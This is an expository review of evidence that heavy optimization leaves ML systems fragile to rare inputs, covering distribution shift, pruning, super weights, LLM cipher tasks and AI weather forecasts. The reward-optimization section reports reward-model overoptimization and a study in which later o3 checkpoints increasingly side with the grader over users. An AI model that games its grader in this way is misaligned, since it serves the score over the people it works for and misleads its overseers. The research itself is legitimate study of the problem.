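An average over a shifted test set can also hide examples on which networks that are more accurate on ordinary data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 networks per dataset and used an algorithm to search the shifted data for such examples. For chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images. It was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of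 them, so the strong overall trend must come from the remaining 23%. The largest such subsets covered half the shifted data for online comments and a quarter for wildlife photographs, but only 6% for objects drawn in different styles.

A search for a negative correlation can find one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using some networks and measured the correlation on others. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two groups of networks had entirely different designs. The most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so the subsets were not simply the hardest images. Certain conditions of the lung's lining were more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set. Choosing the network with the best test score is a form of optimization pressure, and a hospital that does this could therefore choose a worse network for a large and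 identifiable group of patients. The study doesn't show that training any one network for longer would harm these patients.

The correlation reported in *Accuracy on the Line* may be so regular partly because of the tests that researchers happened to use. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the misleading clues do not shift in most popular test sets, so these tests cannot reveal a network's dependence on them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Noisy data and irrelevant features are both common outside the laboratory, but nobody has established how often they reverse the correlation there.

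### Larger models, broader data and longer training

Recent studies of scale mostly find that larger models are more robust to shifts. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyzes how a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models, learns a task from examples in its input. The largest change of task that it can withstand grows with the square root of its capacity, so doubling that change takes four times the capacity. Tests on 21 pretrained models from five families showed the same general trend, although very deep models gained less than the theory predicts. In text retrieval, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that robustness to shifts improves smoothly with model size, but more gradually than ordinary performance, so the gap between the two again widens even though larger models do not get worse on unfamiliar text.

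*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests classifiers that learn what each class looks like instead of only how to tell classes apart. Larger versions did better on shifted satellite images and online comments. But on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, a small version did significantly better on images from a new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because Camelyon17 has limited training data for so large a model.

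Broad pretraining seems to remove many of the reversals, but it makes them harder to test for. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that had learned from pictures and text together, without training them on the collections in question. Even on the subsets where ordinary networks showed a reversal, the reported correlations for these models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The models may have seen the test pictures before, or both halves of the comparison may have been equally unfamiliar to them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about web data, which covers so many styles that a supposedly unseen one may already be in the training set. Whether a model handles a sketch because it has seen many sketches or because it generalizes well makes no difference to a user, but it matters for HOT, since in the first case the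 sketch was an expected shock.

Particle collider experiments provide a cleaner example, because physicists can state exactly how the training data differ from the test data. A collision can produce a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and classifiers are used to identify whether a quark or a gluon started it. In *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging*, Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) trained classifiers on jets simulated by one program, PYTHIA, and tested them on jets simulated by another, HERWIG. The more complex networks separated PYTHIA jets better, but their scores changed by a larger percentage on HERWIG jets. This doesn't settle the causal claim, because a more complex network could still score higher on both.

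Their case study comes closer. They used a large and a small network to estimate the share of quark jets in mixed samples.

| Sample | True share | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYTHIA | 50% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| HERWIG | 50% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| HERWIG, corrected | 50% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| PYTHIA | 25% | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| HERWIG | 25% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| HERWIG, corrected | 25% | 30.5% | 26.8% |

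The correction uses additional classifiers to make jets from one program resemble those from the other. In every HERWIG row, the large network's estimate after the shift is further from the truth than the small network's, even though the large network is the more accurate classifier. Gambhir and colleagues call the small network unbiased after the correction and the large one biased. For the 50% sample, this is partly because the small network's estimates are less certain. It is off by 2.2 points with a standard error of 1.7, while the large network is off by 2.9 with a standard error of 0.6. The small network's advantage is much clearer for the 25% sample, where it is off by 1.8 points and the large network by 5.5.

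Among these experiments, the best support for the causal claim comes from tests of changes inside the system. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens (pieces of text), then added random noise to the weights and measured how well the models still predicted ordinary text. Without noise, longer pretraining always improved the predictions. But the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Up to a point, the noisy models still improved with more pretraining, because the gain from training exceeded the extra damage. Past that point, more pretraining made their predictions worse, and the point came earlier when the noise was stronger. This is outcome B, with damage to the weights as the rare shock.

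Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it produced the same pattern. OLMo-1B is a public language model with about a billion weights. Before instruction tuning, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it did over 2% worse on several standard tests. The public versions also differed in their learning rates, but Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their experiments on small models.

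OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many weights, showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B has trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per weight and OLMo-7B on about 430, while a well-known guideline is about 20. The decline may therefore require very long training relative to a model's size. Whether OLMo-7B would also decline with more data is an open question.

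### Compressed networks

Tighter resource limits are another form of optimization pressure, and in the PLR model they increase losses from rare events the most. In the three-event example with β = 1, halving the budget adds 1.4 to the loss from the common event A and 13.5 to the loss from the rare event C.

Developers tighten limits similarly when they compress a network to save memory and energy. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. They compared these networks' accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with that of uncompressed networks. The last column gives the number of classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average did.

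| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers | 76.5% | 119 |

At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, so the effect of removing 30% of the weights may be very small. The effect is clear when more weights are removed. Some affected classes did better relative to the average, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The modest decline in overall accuracy therefore came from large declines in a few classes.

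The pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were already difficult for unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these pictures made up about a tenth of the test set, and an unpruned network classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all pictures. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe pictures that pruning had affected and pictures it had not. The affected pictures more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%) and more often showed several objects (59% against 40%). Some of the apparent damage was therefore on pictures with no clear right answer. But the pruned networks were also more sensitive to noise, blur and fog, and to the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.

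ImageNet's classes are all roughly the same size, so the experiment provides little evidence about rarity itself. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) studies pruning on medical images, in which some diseases are much more common than others. Across all the image collections, network designs and pruning methods in the study, pruning generally harmed recognition of rare diseases earlier and more severely than recognition of common ones, with exceptions for individual diseases. The paper suggests that a network develops redundant ways of recognizing common diseases but depends on fewer connections for rare ones, so pruning is more likely to remove connections that are essential for recognizing a rare disease.

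Pruning made the networks smaller, but slightly worse on average and much worse on some cases. This agrees with the PLR model on what happens when resources shrink, but it isn't the full HOT trade-off, in which common cases improve and rare ones get worse.

### Optimizing a learned reward

In all the experiments described so far, developers could check whether an answer was right. They can't do this for a request for advice, so they often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score is a proxy for what people want, and too much training can raise it without bringing the answers any closer to what people want.

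*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in an artificial setting where the true reward was known. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. Other reward models learned from its judgments, and language models then trained to score well with these imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) writes it out, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

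R(d) = d × (α − β log d), with d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the model's outputs has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the size of the imitation reward model and on its training data. (They have nothing to do with the α and β of the earlier formulas.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point:

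d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The gold score returns to its starting level at e × d*, about 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times as far when measured by KL itself. Further optimization leaves the model worse than before training.

Neither a larger language model nor a common safeguard solved the problem. Larger language models were better overall and gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at a similar distance, with a similar gap between the two scores. The safeguard, a penalty on KL, didn't measurably improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits newer methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. In that paper, a language model, GPT-4, judged the answers, so the measure of true quality was itself an approximation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the rise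 and fall as the established pattern, and uses the term overoptimization only for the fall.

In this decline, the true reward falls on average over ordinary requests, whereas HOT predicts that a system does worse in rare cases in exchange for doing better in common ones. A closer parallel is the aging immune system in Stromberg and Carlson's simulation, which kept adapting after it had passed its best point. The reward model, however, does look robust yet fragile. It scores answers like those in its training data fairly accurately, but optimization moves the language model toward answers that it scores inaccurately. Training thus makes rare inputs common, as an attacker would.

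Reinforcement learning can also change what a model is trying to achieve without the change showing in ordinary cases. If pleasing the grader and helping the user usually require the same answer, most tests won't show which one the model is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on invented documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Both beliefs are necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain programming style might adopt that style after inferring that users like it too.

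They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and later versions sided more with the grader. The causal claim needs this kind of evidence, in which one system becomes worse for the user in an unusual situation as its training continues. But the researchers created the conflict artificially, and the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in real use or how much harm they do.

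The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, offers a theoretical account of how such tendencies spread. It relates the change in a trait's average between rounds of selection to how strongly the trait is correlated with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model where each action has a hidden quality that determines the reward and a trait that doesn't affect it. The trait became more common during training when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

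In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. If they are right, more variety would favor shared skills, which helped the rarest event most in the earlier example with a shared budget. It would also favor pleasing the grader, which is useful in every training environment but harmful wherever the grader is wrong.

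### Changing the objective

Newman and colleagues made their forest safer by changing what the designer maximized, and the same approach is available for neural networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a method that divides the training data into groups and minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over w of [max over groups g of L_g(w)]

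L_g is the average loss on group g, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points compared with ordinary training on a language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

Training a large network to minimize its loss on the worst-performing group failed at first. Such a network can fit every training example perfectly, which brings the loss of every group to nearly zero and leaves the method nothing to correct. Its errors on the worst group appear only on new examples. The method worked once training also included a strong penalty on large weights or stopped early, so the better objective helped only when combined with less optimization pressure. Developers also have to know in advance which groups matter. Related methods avoid this requirement by minimizing the worst loss over all distributions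 close to the training data, but an unforeseen shock may lie outside that range too.

Another method, invariant risk minimization, trains a model to rely on clues that predict the label equally well in several training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested it on text classification with three datasets and three kinds of misleading shortcut. On ordinary data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than training to minimize the average loss. When the shortcuts were reversed to point to the wrong answer, it was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

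Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the reversal happens and how much harm it does. A method that lost 5 points on ordinary cases and gained 30 on reversed ones would improve average accuracy only if more than one case in seven were reversed. If a mistake on a reversed case did a hundred times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, the method would reduce total harm even if only one case in 600 were reversed.

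Methods designed for unfamiliar data have a disappointing record on more general tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned training on the average loss did as well as these methods. The choice of tests may partly explain this result. If most of them contain no reversed clues, according to the work on misspecified benchmarks, a method that avoids such clues has little to gain and still loses the accuracy that using them would add.

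### Which kinds of pressure do harm

The effect of optimization on rare cases depends on what developers change. Broader data helps most consistently, because it makes some rare shocks common and what the network learns from it carries over to others. More training and more capacity usually help too, as long as the patterns in the training data still hold and the weights aren't changed afterward. If either condition fails, further training can make the network perform worse. Tightening resources hurts performance on uncommon cases first, and optimizing a proxy too far eventually hurts performance on common ones as well. HOT describes the effect of tight resources best, but it poorly describes most large image classifiers, whose performance on shifted data has tended to improve with their performance on ordinary data.

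## Language models: rare inputs and damage to single weights

Rare inputs are often also difficult, so the fairest tests of the profile claim compare tasks that take the same amount of work but differ in how often they occur in the training text.

### Equally hard tasks, common and rare

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure decodes them all, but people use some shifts far more than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea.

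In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode ordinary English sentences written in a shift cipher. They told the models which shift to use and showed them an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. With every other shift, including 2, it decoded fewer than 3%.

The table shows this and other results for GPT-4. The first five rows compare a common task with a rare one. The last three keep the task the same and compare a probable answer with an improbable one.

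| Task | Common case | Accuracy | Rare case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Write in Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |
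| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Jumbled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Jumbled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumbled words | 2% |

GPT-4's trouble with sorting words in reverse alphabetical order doesn't come from a general difficulty with working backwards, because it sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). Ascending and descending order appear with similar frequency in web text, but alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

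GPT-4 showed the same bias when counting. In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. When it counted words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in web text (rank correlation 0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). It also did better on common numbers than on their immediate neighbors, which take about as long to count to.

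McCoy and colleagues trace these errors to the task of predicting text. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

With a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But if the model decodes imperfectly, several sentences remain possible. Suppose the letters favor the right sentence over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the similar sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The model will then choose the wrong one. In one test with a shift of 12, the correct output was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

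A system that predicts text should generally lean toward common sentences, because when the input is unclear the common sentence is usually right. This lowers the average error but makes errors more likely when the right answer is unusual, a tradeoff similar to the forester's in HOT. The formula also implies that the bias should shrink as a model gets better at the task itself, because the input then leaves less doubt.

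### A reasoning model on the same tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. In their paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared. o1-preview formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones.

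A remaining difference can be hard to detect when scores are this close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview again did substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13 when the answer was a highly probable sentence, but not when it was less probable. It also wrote much more hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

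The effect of improbable answers remained large. The table gives error rates for decoding ciphers.

| Model | Errors, most probable answers | Errors, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 87% |
| o1-preview | 8% | 53% |

This is outcome A from the introduction. The gap grew from 38 to 45 percentage points, but o1-preview makes far fewer errors than GPT-4 on improbable answers. On most of the rare tasks, the gap nearly closed. Both results count against the causal claim.

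The comparison isn't clean, however. The 2023 tests asked for immediate answers, while o1-preview reasons before answering, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. OpenAI also hasn't published the details of the model's training, which could have included similar puzzles.

There is little later evidence. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got at most 36% of texts exactly right with a shift of 12, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got none right. Both models are older than o1-preview. No published study seems to have repeated the paired tests on the frontier models of 2026. Those models can often run code, and a short program shifts letters by 12 as easily as by 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest running code as a possible remedy.

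### Facts that few documents mention

Reasoning lets a model work out a rare cipher but not where a minor poet was born. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both a trivia question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

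The rare questions were not harder for people. On another set of questions, people were most accurate on the rarest facts, although they had the relevant text in front of them.

To check that the documents made the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-weight model, then retrained it from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data.

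This shows that a model learns a fact because the training text mentions it often, but not that common facts crowd out rare ones, as they would in the PLR model. A direct test would remove the common facts and check whether the model then learns more of the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues examined only the questions whose documents they had removed, so they did not test this.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). If this trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in the study, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, which also differ in their data and training. The upward trend is more informative and is consistent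 with the PLR model, in which a larger budget also improves performance on rare cases.

Collecting more text of the same sort would probably help less than hoped, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that the counts of relevant documents had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections.

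Letting the model look things up worked much better. Smaller models given the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer were most accurate on the rarest facts, as people were. An ordinary search program that supplied three paragraphs also raised accuracy at every level of rarity, most of all for rare facts, although it still found common facts somewhat more easily. Much of the weakness on rare facts therefore comes from making the model rely on memory, and developers can reduce that weakness without retraining.

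Standard tests may barely detect the remaining weakness on rare facts. The trivia questions in the study mostly concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, so a model could score well while knowing very little about rarer subjects. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current evaluation practices obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

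### Reworded problems

Another way to hold difficulty fixed is to reword a problem without changing its answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) reworded 677 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. It replaced the characters' names in about half of them and changed the number format in the rest, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table shows how often a model solved the original but failed on the reworded version.

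| Model | New names | New number format | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the number problems still fell by at least 26 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 63.1% of them, so it must have solved at least that many in their original form and at most 36.9% after the change.

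Han and colleagues also tried to locate the source of the errors inside the models by copying parts of a model's internal activity on the original problem into its processing of the reworded one. Doing this at a single layer restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The same failure can thus come from one vulnerable place in a network or from changes spread throughout it, which are harder to repair.

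All three models are small, date from 2023 and 2024, and are far less capable than the best current models. The link to rarity is also indirect, because "5 dollars" is a common phrase. The models may have seen the original problems or close copies in training, which would make even an ordinary rewording comparatively rare.

Somewhat more capable models also lose accuracy. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random wording changes lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy on GSM8K from 63% to 52%, a relative loss of 17%. The relative loss was 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 17% and 39% for five small open models. The two more capable models still scored well above the others after the changes, which is again outcome A. But their scores on the unaltered problems were surprisingly low. Han and colleagues write that recent open models routinely exceed 75% on this collection, so the test setup may have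 lowered every model's score.

GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash are inexpensive models from 2025, and there don't seem to be comparable results for the frontier models of 2026. Individual failures are easy to find in some models. The paper *perturber* (October 2026) lists twelve cases in which a change as slight as a typo or a doubled space changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from right to wrong. The list contains only failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

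### Random faults in memory

HOT also predicts sensitivity to flaws inside a system, such as a misplaced tree in a firebreak. The simplest equivalent in a language model is one wrong weight.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 13 million random hardware faults in open models, with one fault per run. Some faults altered an intermediate result of a calculation, and others flipped two bits of a stored weight. (Modern memory normally corrects a single flipped bit.) Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst combination of model, task and fault.

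The outputs were more damaged than these averages suggest. On multiple-choice tests, the average loss was only 1.65%, because a fault often changes a model's scores for the options without changing which one is highest. When a model has to write its answer, an early mistake can affect everything after it, and the average loss was 3.2%. On arithmetic problems, memory faults caused repeated or meaningless text in about 13% of outputs. Other faults produced fluent text with a wrong answer, which a user is less likely to notice.

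The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. A 16-bit weight stores its size partly as an exponent, and flipping the exponent's highest bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. That value corrupts a whole column of the layer's output, and then the entire output of the next layer. Two random flips among the 16 bits have a one in eight chance of hitting that exponent bit.

Compressing the models to 4 or 8 bits per weight limited how much a flipped bit could change a weight's value, and the models kept almost 100% of their performance. Hooker and colleagues had found that storing weights with fewer digits disproportionately reduced accuracy on some image classes, so compression can make a network more robust to one disturbance but more fragile to another. Model size made no clear difference to the effect of bit flips between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights.

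### Single critical weights

A random fault will almost never hit the weights that matter most. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero destroys the model's ability to write. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between.

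| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, super activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

In an early layer, the super weight multiplies an input that is already unusually large, producing an enormous value that Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Each later layer adds its output to what it receives instead of replacing it, so the super activation stays the same size through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt.

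The super weight holds down the probability of very common words such as "the". After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the super activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights. If one weight in 7 billion is critical, 13 million random faults have about a 0.2% chance of hitting it. But someone with access to the model can find it by running a single prompt and looking for the spike in the layer's values. The one-kilobyte input described earlier showed the same contrast between random testing and deliberate search.

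Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so that test alone would have badly understated the damage. The researchers found no effect in five other models, but they chose the weights in those models by size alone and may have missed the super weight, which isn't necessarily the largest.

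Training seems to create this concentration. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that such outlying weights emerge gradually, starting early in pre-training. *BERT Busters* (2021) had already reported that removing 24 parameters raised the loss of RoBERTa, an older language model, almost fourfold. Larger models have similar structures. *House of Cards* (2024) identifies a group of "massive weights" in Llama 3 models that makes up about 0.0005% of the 8-billion-weight version and an even smaller share of the 405-billion-weight version.

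This sensitivity to internal flaws matches HOT's prediction and supports the profile claim for damage to a model's parts. Testing the causal claim would also require comparing heavily and lightly trained versions of the same model after each has lost its most important weight. Springer and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding noise to all the weights, and found that long training could leave the damaged model performing worse. Nobody seems to have made the comparison by removing super weights.

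The weakness also varies between models of about the same size. In a small test on arithmetic problems, *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that removing one internal channel from LLaDA-8B reduced it to repeating itself, while removing the corresponding channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only slightly. A model can therefore perform well on average without depending so heavily on one channel.

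## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Researchers can usually only estimate how rare an input was in a language model's training data, but weather records allow a sharper test. A forecaster can find the highest June temperature in the training data for a given place, then identify every later June reading above it. AI forecasts can also be compared with those from traditional physics-based models, which solve equations of atmospheric motion that apply whether or not a record is broken.

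### How the models learn and how to score them

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes in temperatures, winds and pressures on a global grid at one moment and predicts their values some hours later. Training reduces the error, often the squared error, averaged over decades of such examples. Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts several days ahead by using each six-hour forecast as input for the next.

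GraphCast is deterministic, meaning that it gives a single forecast, such as 37°C at noon on Friday. The usual score for such forecasts is the root mean square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error. A probabilistic model produces an ensemble of perhaps 50 possible futures, and the share of them above a threshold serves as the probability of exceeding it. The Brier score for such a probability p is

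(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A related score also covers how far the weather went beyond a threshold u, such as the old record:

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

Here x is the observed value, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 when x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for all these scores. The last two also penalize false alarms, where a forecaster gives a high probability to a record that doesn't happen.

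### The case for fragility

The broadest evidence against AI forecasts comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5 data for 1979–2017 to find the record for each land location and calendar month, then looked for later values that broke it. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many of the heat records, since each location and time counts separately.

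The study compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. HRES predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than every AI model at almost all lead times, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

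The AI models forecast too few records, and the ones they forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the old extreme. HRES's error barely changed with the margin for cold records, and it only mildly underestimated record heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

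*Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. The researchers trained several copies of the model and removed all strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from one copy's data. That copy forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. Other copies were trained without strong storms from either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and they kept some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in the basin that had been removed. The model could therefore generalize to some extent from strong storms in one region to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

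A later study by several of the same authors, on Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, supports the same conclusion. GraphCast predicted the rain well, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that models may handle a locally new event if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. A global model's design distribution covers the whole planet, so an event that breaks a local record can still be similar to others in that distribution.

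A storm can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones in 2020–2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

These results fit unusually well with the claim that heavily optimized AI systems are robust to expected shocks but fragile to rare ones. HRES had less trouble forecasting records than the AI models did, so the difficulty of forecasting records can't alone explain the AI models' errors.

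### Why squared error mutes extremes

Part of the explanation may be the training objective. Suppose that everything known on Monday leaves two possibilities for Wednesday, an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 44°C, and that the record is 40°C. The single number with the smallest expected squared error is the average:

0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 44 = 37.6°C

A perfectly trained model would therefore never forecast a record on such days, even though a record occurs on one in five of them. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, somewhat as a risk-averse objective does, but the model still has to forecast a single number to cover both possibilities.

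The table compares this forecast with two others. One is either 36 or 44, chosen at random with the right odds, and the other is always 44.

| Forecast | RMS error, all days | Average error, record days | RMS error, record days | Days with a record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 37.6°C | 3.2 | −6.4 | 6.4 | 0% |
| One possibility at random | 4.5 | −6.4 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Always 44°C | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

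The last row illustrates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If we score only the days when a record was broken, a forecaster who predicts a record every day gets the best score.

Choosing days by their outcome also makes the underestimation grow with the margin, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record*. Suppose that the ideal forecast is 38°C and that actual temperatures vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Days above 40°C average about 41.1°C, so the forecast for them is too low by an average of 3.1 degrees. Days above 42°C average about 42.7°C, which raises the average error to 4.7 degrees. The growing error that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore appear in a model with no cap.

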